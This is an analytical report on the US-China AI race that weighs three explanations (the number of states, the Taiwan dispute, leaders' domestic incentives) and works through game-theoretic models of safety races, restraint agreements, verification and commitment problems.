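# Why the United States and China race on AI: the number of states, territorial disputes such as Taiwan, and leaders' domestic incentives

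## The US-China AI race and three explanations of it

The AI race between the United States and China is a competition in which each side speeds up its AI development because it fears that the other will get ahead. The two governments and the companies that build the models compete over advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the world's best, and over the computing power needed to build them. A single general-purpose model can write, program, answer scientific questions and operate other software, whereas older AI systems each did one job.

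Researchers disagree about why the race happens. One explanation is that too many states are building advanced AI for any of them to agree on restraint. Another is that older disputes, above all the one over Taiwan, carry over into AI. A third is that leaders gain at home when people see them competing for the lead. Each explanation identifies a driver, which is a condition that supposedly starts the race or intensifies it.

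### The quarrel over "arms race"

In the strict sense, an arms race is a contest in weapons and soldiers. The defence analyst Paul Scharre applies the term only when the military spending of two or more countries grows at abnormal rates, as it did in Britain and Germany before the First World War. By the crude estimates available, American and Chinese military spending on AI falls far short of that. In the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) agrees with Scharre that the AI competition is not an arms race in the strict sense, but keeps the term as a metaphor for states that react to the fear of falling behind.

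Much of the money for AI comes from investors and goes into civilian products. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) cites Stanford University's figures for private AI investment, which are $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude state funds, so they probably understate Chinese spending more than American spending.

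The race may also never produce a decisive winner. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if its power jumped too fast for others to match and the new system could undermine a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate. If AI instead spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, a country that starts behind can keep rough military parity. Katzke and Futerman wrote that the dominant view in American politics was that the United States should preserve a general technological lead over China, which is a different aim from reaching superintelligence first.

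Some critics would drop the phrase altogether. Two technology-policy scholars, Justin Sherman and Jeffrey Ding, object that an international community of researchers develops AI, so describing it as a race between nations misrepresents who does the work. Kot replies that governments shape how much international exchange takes place. That is true, but a state's power to interrupt research is not the same as driving it. Sherman also complains that the phrase lumps many different technologies together. Kot answers this objection better, pointing out that one general-purpose model now does many of the jobs that once needed separate systems.

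A more basic dispute is whether a race exists at all. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the competition for dominance as "unavoidably already underway". It recommends that the United States extend its lead as far as it can, because near-equality with an uncooperative China would set off a race to the bottom on norms. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that there is a race, because China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has yet imposed the level of secrecy seen in the nuclear arms race. Washington has also been inconsistent, loosening its export controls enough to let some powerful Nvidia chips go to China.

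The two sides are partly talking about different things. CNAS means a broad contest for the lead in AI, which Kot reports most experts in Washington believe is happening. Rendall and colleagues doubt that both countries are sprinting to superintelligence, and there is little public evidence that China is. The three explanations are meant to account for the broad contest.

### The security dilemma

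A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. No authority stands above states to protect them, and no state can be certain what another intends. When one state arms, even purely for defence, its neighbour has to consider that it might attack, and arms as well. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up less secure even though neither wanted to fight.

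AI aggravates the problem, partly because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A model that plans deliveries for a retailer could also plan them for an army. Kot argues that the difficulty depends on the country as much as on the technology. Foreigners have little reason to trust an assurance that a chip is for civilian use if the government can pressure private firms and civilian and military industry are closely linked. From the 1990s the United States approved exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly help the military. Officials found that distinction harder to maintain as the Chinese state drew companies and the army closer together, and in October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country. They described the rules as a limit on China's military. A semiconductor expert told the *New York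 Times* that, five years earlier, rules like these would have sounded like an act of war.

Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, expect a project to build superintelligence to be clearly separate from civilian AI and the rest of the economy, so that inspectors could recognise it. This may be right about a dedicated government project, but it fits less well with 2026, when companies build the leading models and sell them to the public.

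Progress in AI is also hard to observe. Governments can count ships and missile silos by satellite, but AI is harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Tests of what models can do are imprecise and often inaccurate. Each government therefore has to guess how far the other has got, and a cautious one will guess high and hurry. Rendall and colleagues also worry about the opposite error, in which both governments overrate themselves and go to war, each expecting to win.

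### How far apart the two countries are

The newest figure for the gap comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which calculates that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026. This is the time since those models first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it, while a proprietary model stays on its owner's machines. The paper therefore compares open-weight models with proprietary ones, and its result can stand in for the gap between the two countries only because the leading proprietary models are American. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

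Other measures give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI compares the two countries directly and finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and by between four and 14 months overall. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put China's DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not access. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in computer security, where the best of them is China's GLM-5.3.

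The gap sounds much smaller when reported as a percentage. Stanford's figure was 2.7% in April 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, reported around 3% in October. These numbers do not really conflict with a lag of months. On Epoch AI's index, a strong American model of December 2025 scored about 152, and Epoch AI found that open-weight models were 8 points behind closed ones on average in early 2026. Eight points is about 5% of 152, but it is also roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5.

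The estimated gap is about three to eight months, depending on the models and the test. Estimates for particular skills are less certain. For example, CAISI based its estimate of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an earlier Kimi model, on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. All these comparisons also exclude models that companies have built but not released, which a rival government would most like to know about.

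### The dispute over Taiwan

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people off the Chinese coast, with its own elected government, army and currency. The People's Republic of China, ruled by the Communist Party from Beijing since 1949, regards Taiwan as part of China but has never governed it. Beijing says it prefers peaceful unification but reserves the right to use force, under conditions set out in a 2005 law. Taiwan's government is still called the Republic of China, the name of the state that lost the civil war on the mainland and moved to Taipei in 1949. Its present leaders hold that the island is already sovereign and that neither side is subordinate to the other, so they need no declaration of independence. The United States has recognised Beijing as the sole legal government of China since 1979. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without agreeing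 with it. The Taiwan Relations Act, also passed in 1979, provides for selling the island defensive weapons and maintaining America's capacity to resist an attack on it, but does not promise that the United States would fight, and Washington has traditionally left that question open.

The island matters to AI for a separate reason as well, because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

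### Three claims that could be false

*The number of states.* On this explanation, the more states build advanced AI, the harder it becomes for Washington and Beijing to agree on limits, and the faster both of them go. Each additional competitor has to sign an agreement, accept inspections and refrain from cheating, and can benefit if the others hold back. If this is right, talks should stall over third countries, with one side refusing a limit because, for example, India or a Gulf state had not accepted it. Competition should also speed up as more states approach the frontier. If it is wrong, the two would race just as hard with no other state near them, and their talks would fail over bilateral issues.

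The second explanation is that territorial disputes, and Taiwan's status in particular, make the AI race more intense. A territorial dispute is a conflict between governments over who rightfully rules a piece of land or sea. A government that thinks it may have to fight over Taiwan has more to lose from having weaker AI, and it may suspend AI talks to protest events in the Taiwan Strait. Making progress on one issue depend on another is called issue linkage. If this explanation is right, AI talks should stop and restart as tension over Taiwan rises and falls, planners should justify AI programmes by citing a possible war there, and rivals with a territorial dispute should race harder than rivals without one. If AI policy in Washington and Beijing did not respond to events in the Strait, that would count against the explanation.

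The territorial explanation is hard to test for two reasons. The Taiwan dispute dates from 1949, so by itself it cannot explain why an AI race began when it did, only why the race is so intense or so hard to stop. The race may also worsen the dispute. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to become a war. If so, tension over the island and competition in AI could rise together even if the dispute did not cause the race.

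The domestic explanation is that leaders push the race because they gain support at home by appearing to compete for first place and lose it by appearing to give way. If so, compromise should lose them support, while talk of winning should bring approval, or at least protection from political rivals, and should grow louder when a leader's position is at stake. The explanation fails if leaders race even though citizens are indifferent or prefer caution, or if policy follows the other country's actions rather than the domestic political calendar. China's leaders face no competitive elections, so the support they seek would have to come from the party elite or nationalist opinion. Kot notes that scholars have studied the domestic side of Chinese behaviour much less, partly because the system is so opaque.

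Evidence that a leader benefits politically from toughness would not show that domestic politics is driving the race. The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that an arms race may simply reflect a dangerous environment, in which case tough policies are popular because they are sensible. To show that domestic politics is driving it, one needs some idea of what a government would have done without those political incentives.

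### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative to these three explanations is expected gain. Governments may want advanced AI because it promises faster growth and stronger armed forces, and would pursue it even if they had few competitors, no dispute over Taiwan and voters who took little interest. Katzke and Futerman give a military version of this argument, in which a state that expects superintelligence to give its first owner decisive superiority cannot tolerate coming second, and fear alone is enough to make it race. In another version, rising powers need new technology to overtake the dominant power, which tries to cut off their supply. Kot objects that such accounts take each country's ambition as given and neglect how each reacts to the other. Still, it is hard to find a better explanation than expected gain for why both countries invest heavily in AI, so the three drivers have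 to explain something that expected gain does not.

Competition between companies may also explain the race. Firms compete for customers and investors, and describing the contest as national can win them lighter regulation or government contracts. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry. Kot examines the argument that profit-seeking firms drive the military competition and calls the evidence anecdotal so far. This explanation is easy to confuse with the one about leaders' incentives. The two differ in whether shareholders or politicians gain, though in practice both may.

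Finally, each side may be wrong about the other. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. The story could also become true, because China may feel compelled to race if it hears often enough that it is already in one. If mistaken belief is the main cause, better information should slow both countries down.

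### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal theory, mostly game theory, shows what follows from stated assumptions. It can establish that extra competitors raise the danger under some conditions and lower it under others, but not which conditions hold for the United States and China. Experiments come closest to proving cause and effect, because the researcher changes one factor for randomly chosen subjects and compares the results. But the subjects are usually students, members of the public or AI models playing the role of governments, and they have little at stake.

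Statistics on earlier arms races cover real governments and many cases. But hostile states are likely to have both a territorial dispute and a large army, whichever came first, so a correlation between the two does not show that disputes cause arms races. The data also cover races in ships, troops and missiles, which governments ordered and foreigners could count, so the findings may not apply to AI. A case study can follow one decision from motive to result, but it is harder to generalize from. Kot acknowledges this limitation in a thesis based on a single case, American export controls on China.

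The recent record of talks, laws and speeches is the only evidence about the AI race itself. It is good evidence of timing. If Beijing breaks off AI talks days after an arms sale to Taiwan and gives the sale as its reason, we can be fairly confident that the two are linked. The record is much weaker evidence of motive, because a president who promises to beat China could give the same speech out of fear, to win votes, or under the influence of a chip company.

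## Game theory on whether more states make a race more dangerous

An extra competitor could make a race more dangerous by pushing everyone to take bigger risks, or by making it harder for them to agree to hold back. Game theorists mostly study these effects separately. Models of risk-taking usually describe a single contest with a winner, while models of restraint describe states that can retaliate if another state cheats. The number of competitors matters in both, but adding more does not always make the race more dangerous.

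### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work starts from. In it, n teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

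The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If μ is 4, that is a modest gain, because capabilities can differ by as much as four points. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping enough precautions.

A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team receives 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team loses when a rival succeeds in its place. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

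Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

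Because the n teams are identical, they all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the AI is safe with probability s and the team gains e by being the one that built it. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

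In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is 1 − s:

risk = 1 − μ/(en), when μ is below en.

If μ is at least e times the number of teams, every team chooses total safety and the risk is zero. When μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The reason is that a team risks less by being careless when it has more rivals. Its poor precautions only matter if it wins, and it wins less often as rivals multiply. Yet carelessness helps it to win just as much against ten rivals as against one, since ε/μ does not contain n.

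Things work differently when every team knows every capability. The strongest team then only has to worry about the runner-up. Call the gap in capability between them Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and that is also roughly what it would receive on average. If it stays behind it receives s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can afford that much safety and no more. With n teams the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), and the risk becomes

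risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), when μ is below e.

The formula also holds when μ equals e. When both equal 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%. Extra teams raise the risk here because they make it more likely that another team is close behind the leader.

The no-information formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 run the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. We therefore can't judge much about the danger from the number of states without some idea of how hostile they are. If the dispute over Taiwan has already pushed enmity between Washington and Beijing close to 1, their race could be very dangerous even if no other state joined it. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between every pair of teams, which fits poorly because some of the newcomers would be American allies.

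### When an extra team makes the race safer

The exception arises when each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Weak teams then cut corners and strong ones do not need to. A team with capability x chooses s = x/K, where K = en − e + 1, and any team with a capability of K or more chooses total safety. When μ is at least K, the risk is

risk = Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, K is 1.5 and the risk is 4.7% for two teams. For five teams, K rises to 3 but the risk falls slightly, to 4.0%. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks, and that a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

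In this example, each added rival also raises K, the level at which a team feels safe enough to take full precautions. With five teams, the winner falls below K 24% of the time, compared with 14% with two. But the winner among five tends to fall only just below K, so when it takes less than full precautions, it gives up a sixth of its safety on average, compared with a third for the winner between two.

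The table compares the three cases at both sets of values.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4, e = 0.5 | Five teams, μ = 4, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

The exception is also narrow, because an extra competitor lowers the risk only when skill matters far more than recklessness, the teams are few, and none of them knows the others' capabilities. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the risk is lowest with three or four teams, at about 3.1%, and reaches 12.5% with seven. If μ is 1, the risk is 56% with two teams and 72% with five. The United States and China partly know each other's capabilities, because published tests show roughly how far apart they are. If they knew each other's capabilities exactly, going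 from two teams to five would more than double the risk at an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4.

All these results assume that the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) instead model a race in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. They call a race decisive if small leads improve the odds a lot, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities can reduce the danger if states learn that they are far apart and relax, but it can increase the danger if they learn that they are close and start cutting corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that openness is often more dangerous than secrecy, but in the newer model this holds only when the race is highly decisive.

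Emery-Xu and colleagues consider only two players, so they have no result on how the number of states affects danger. But extra states make it more likely that the top two are close, and their work suggests that this closeness is much more dangerous in a decisive race than in an indecisive one. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as Katzke and Futerman think possible, a third or fourth competitor should do less harm than *Racing to the Precipice* implies.

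### Races between several companies

Two models from 2026 vary the number of competitors, though the competitors are companies rather than states. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and the danger rises.

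They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources can make the race safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but it makes the race more dangerous when the number is above it.

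Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race between labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI models more capable. Faster labs have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. With two labs, each devotes 11% of its computing power to improving capabilities, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the share rises to 50% and the risk to 75%. With four or five, the share is 95%, the maximum in Gan's model, and the risk is 81%.

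As the number of labs grows, each speeds up for two reasons. It has more rivals from whom it can take the prize, and it bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed creates. The second reason depends on assuming that total danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. Gan also considers the case where each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Individual labs may then slow down as others enter, but the overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

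Gan took the 75% for three labs from a published scenario and fitted the model to it, so the percentages are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, but even the direction might differ for governments, which presumably care about harm to their citizens, while the firms in these models ignore it. A new state also tends to bring its own money and engineers, so the fixed pool in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model fits states less well than companies, although states compete for chips from the same few factories. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race game to larger groups, with language models among the players.

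### Keeping up restraint

Agreements usually hold because cheating now would leave the cheat worse off later. That threat is absent from a single race, so the following example adds it. The numbers are invented to illustrate the logic.

Suppose n states each decide every year whether to hold back their AI development. A state that holds back loses c and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of b. Because c is larger than b, each state would do better in any single year by racing. But nb is larger than c, so all of them are better off if they all hold back than if they all race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose also that once any state races, all of them race from then on.

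If everyone holds back, each state earns nb − c every year. A state that defects keeps the benefit of the others' restraint for one year, (n − 1)b, and earns nothing afterwards. Let δ be the weight on the future, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much next year's payoff counts compared with this year's. Holding back forever is then worth (nb − c)/(1 − δ). Restraint lasts if this is at least (n − 1)b, which rearranges to

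δ ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

With c = 2 and b = 1.5, each of two states earns 1 a year by holding back, or 1.5 once by defecting. Restraint lasts if δ is at least 0.33, so even fairly impatient governments could keep it up.

With five states, the answer depends on whether b, the value of each state's restraint to every state, changes as the number of states grows. If b stays at 1.5, a state earns 5.5 a year by holding back and 6 once by defecting. The threshold drops to 0.08, so restraint is easier than with two states. If b instead shrinks to 3/n, or 0.6, a state earns 1 a year by holding back and 2.4 once by defecting, and the threshold rises to 0.58. Under this assumption, the threshold approaches two-thirds as more states join but never exceeds it.

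The shrinking benefit is the better assumption for AI restraint. A fixed benefit might suit shared safety research, where every contributor produces results that the others can use. But if the point of restraint is to avoid a catastrophe, the catastrophe is the same whether two states or five could cause it, so avoiding it is not worth two and a half times as much to each state when there are five. The shrinking-benefit assumption is probably a little pessimistic, since each additional programme adds some danger of its own.

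Both versions also treat every state's restraint as equally useful, which is doubtful. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement they would get if all three slowed down, which is less than a proportional third. Much of the benefit comes only when the last lab joins. American and Chinese restraint would lose much of its value if a third state at the frontier carried on. A state several years behind would matter far less, because it has little to hold back.

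Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse a similar agreement between two blocs, verified by devices built into AI chips. Once one bloc catches the other cheating, the agreement collapses into a race. Aarne and Petrie set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. The agreement is stable if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance that the race avoids catastrophe and by the cheat's chance of winning, is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a bloc gains by cheating only if it thinks it has at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

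More blocs could make cheating either less or more attractive. A bloc that cheated would have more rivals to beat, but each bloc would also have a smaller share of the peaceful future to lose, so winning everything would be worth more by comparison.

### Inspections and false alarms

More states also mean more inspection. If each of n states wants to check every other for itself, the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2, which is 1 for two states, 10 for five and 45 for ten. A joint inspectorate that visited each state once would avoid most of that growth, if every state trusted it.

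A joint inspectorate would still raise false alarms. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each state has a 5% chance every year of being wrongly accused of cheating, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 10% for two states, 23% for five and 40% for ten. If no state cheats but a single false alarm ends the agreement, it would last about ten years on average with two states, a little over four with five and two and a half with ten.

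False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because a state has less reason to protect an agreement that will probably collapse anyway. Adding them to the previous example with the shrinking benefit raises the required weight on the future from 0.33 to 0.37 for two states and from 0.58 to 0.75 for five. For ten states it rises above 1, so restraint cannot last however patient they are. Much of this effect comes from the rule that one alarm ends the agreement. An agreement that allowed a second inspection, or suspended restraint for a few months instead of abandoning it, would survive far more false alarms.

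The cost of monitoring can also determine whether countries can pause a race and for how long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries pay for monitoring, which must be good enough that neither gains by secretly resuming development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less time to catch up, and monitoring has to improve. In the worked example, the two countries can keep the pause going for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start.

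Gan does not add a third country. If one joined and each country had to watch both of the others, the doubled monitoring would be enough to prevent the pause under the example's assumptions, unless the third country's participation also made the pause considerably more valuable. The example's payoffs are assumed, so the lengths of time are not predictions.

Technical verification may not require every state to trust every other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each rival bloc could build its own security processor into every AI chip, and the chip would lock itself if the processors disagreed. They think the number of blocs should be "ideally two". Countries outside the blocs could also rely on the chips, as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. On this view, the number of groups that distrust each other matters more than the number of states.

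### Large numbers and relative gains

Political scientists debated how the number of actors matters long before anyone modelled AI. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to provide too little of anything that benefits all their members. Each member receives only a small part of the benefit of its own contribution, and organising everyone takes more resources as the group grows. The shrinking b in the example above represents each member's smaller share of the benefit.

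Kenneth Oye applied similar reasoning to states in the volume *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986). With more players, a deal that suits everyone is harder to find, and at least one government is more likely to cheat or fail to control its own officials. Cheating is also harder to punish. If two states have an agreement and one cheats, the other can retaliate by racing again, and only the cheat suffers. If five states have an agreement and one cheats, the other four can retaliate this way only by abandoning the restraint they are still showing each other. They may well prefer to tolerate the cheat, and if everyone foresees this, the threat of retaliation that sustains the agreement is weak.

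Olson also made an exception that fits the AI race. If one member of a group, or a few, would gain enough from a common good to justify providing it themselves, they can do so however large the rest of the group is. The United States and China might gain enough from mutual restraint to tolerate some free-riding by smaller developers, at least while those developers remained well behind.

Duncan Snidal's 1991 article *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* argued that cooperation is not always easier with fewer states. Many scholars thought states avoid deals that help a rival more than themselves, even when both gain, because the rival could later use its advantage against them. Snidal argued that this worry is strongest between two states and fades quickly as others enter. Suppose a deal gives China one unit more than everyone else, and the United States compares itself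 with its average rival. The United States falls behind by one unit if China is its only rival, but by only a quarter of a unit if it has four rivals. A state that refuses deals for fear of one rival's gains may also lose ground to others that accept them.

Snidal's effect may not help much with AI. It is weak when only one rival counts, and American officials compare their country with China much more than with competitors in general. The effect would be stronger if several other states reached the frontier, but *Racing to the Precipice* finds that extra competitors do the most harm in that situation, because they narrow the gap between the leaders. A third strong state could make Washington worry less about what Beijing gains from a treaty, while making both governments worry more about falling behind if there is no treaty.

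### The two-player models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent models of whether rivals would choose restraint have only two players. These models reach different conclusions about whether fear of a catastrophe would stop a race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that state's risk but makes it less likely to win. The outcome depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good a safe win would be. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. Both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each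 pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.

A smaller prize helps. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two states are already racing, and each decides when to deploy its AI. A catastrophe would destroy both, whoever caused it, so the loss is the same whether a state deploys first or lets its rival do so. The prospect of a worse catastrophe therefore gives neither state a reason to wait, and even widens the range of conditions in which states deploy although they expect to lose by doing so.

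The two papers differ on what a state believes it can achieve by stopping. Roussel and colleagues allow a pause to reduce the danger, while in Tan's model the rival will deploy anyway. Tan draws a similar contrast with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, and a large enough risk makes cooperation stable. More states would probably make the real situation more like Tan's model, because a single state pressing ahead can undermine a pause. If each rival has an 80% chance of joining a pause, independently of the others, the chance that all of them join falls from 80% with one rival to 41% with four.

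In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research catches up, because a disaster would end its own profits too. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can temporarily hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model of Armstrong and colleagues cannot capture this reason for openness because it has only a single contest. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

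Hostility also matters in some older two-player work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a technological leader and a laggard. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

None of these papers solves the case of three or more states. In Tan's model, the total harm from a catastrophe is twice what each of the two players takes into account, so with five players it would presumably be five times what each takes into account. Roussel and colleagues justify modeling two players by arguing that few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. They expect more states to leave less room for a pause, but they base this on *Racing to the Precipice*, where the teams cannot make agreements.

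## Theories of territorial disputes and of leaders' domestic incentives

The United States and China could fail to agree on restraint even if no other state were building advanced AI. Political scientists have long studied why two governments end up with an outcome that both dislike, although most of this work concerns war rather than arms races. Some theories are about what the governments are bargaining over and whether they can rely on each other to keep a deal, and others are about what the leaders who negotiate need politically at home.

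### Why states miss deals that both would prefer

War is expensive, so two states should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth an average of $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and A and B would lose the equivalent of shares a and b of the prize by fighting, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A between p − a and p + b of the prize.

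Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of what the states are fighting over. The costs are high when two states have little to fight over, even if a war would do little damage, and low when both care intensely about what they dispute. By this measure, a war between the United States and China has lower costs because of the dispute over Taiwan than it would if they disagreed only about trade.

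Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is that each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to exaggerate. If both states in the example are certain of winning, each demands at least $80, so no split satisfies both. Honest disclosure would help, but it can weaken the state that discloses. In 1904 Japan could not convince Russia of the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. The same problem arises with AI, because a government that proved it could break into a rival's networks would show the rival which weaknesses to repair.

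The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will have good reason to break it after growing stronger. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push harder in the Balkans later, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. In his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

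An arms race is puzzling for the same reason as a war. Both sides spend money and, in the case of AI, probably become less safe, so both should prefer an agreement to build less. Hidden information and unreliable promises can prevent that agreement, just as they can prevent one that would avoid a war.

### A two-period example

The simplest model of a commitment problem has two periods of equal length, with a prize worth 1 in each. State A is getting stronger and would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second. The winner of a war in the first period keeps the prize in both periods.

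If B, the declining state, fights at once, it can expect 2(1 − p₁) − b. If it waits, the most A can offer it in the first period is the whole prize. In the second period A will insist on at least p₂ − a, which it could get by fighting then, so B receives at most 1 − p₂ + a. B therefore prefers to fight now if

2(1 − p₁) − b > 1 + (1 − p₂ + a),

which simplifies to

p₂ − 2p₁ > a + b.

Suppose p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.7 and the war costs each side 0.1. The left side is 0.3 and the right side 0.2, so B fights, expecting 1.5 from war and at most 1.4 from waiting. A expects only 0.3 from this war, so both would prefer a deal that gave A nothing in the first period and 0.4 in the second, leaving B with 1.6 in total. But B knows in advance that A can get 0.6 in the second period by threatening war.

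If p₂ is only 0.5, the left side falls to 0.1 and B does better to wait. This result assumes that B gets all the benefit of avoiding a war in the second period. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Applications* (2023) works through the same model with A making every offer. B then receives only 1 − p₂ − b in the second period, and fights whenever p₂ is more than twice p₁. The table shows B's total in each case if A gives B the whole prize in the first period.

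| A's later chance of winning (p₂) | B fights now | B waits and makes the second offer | B waits and A makes the second offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

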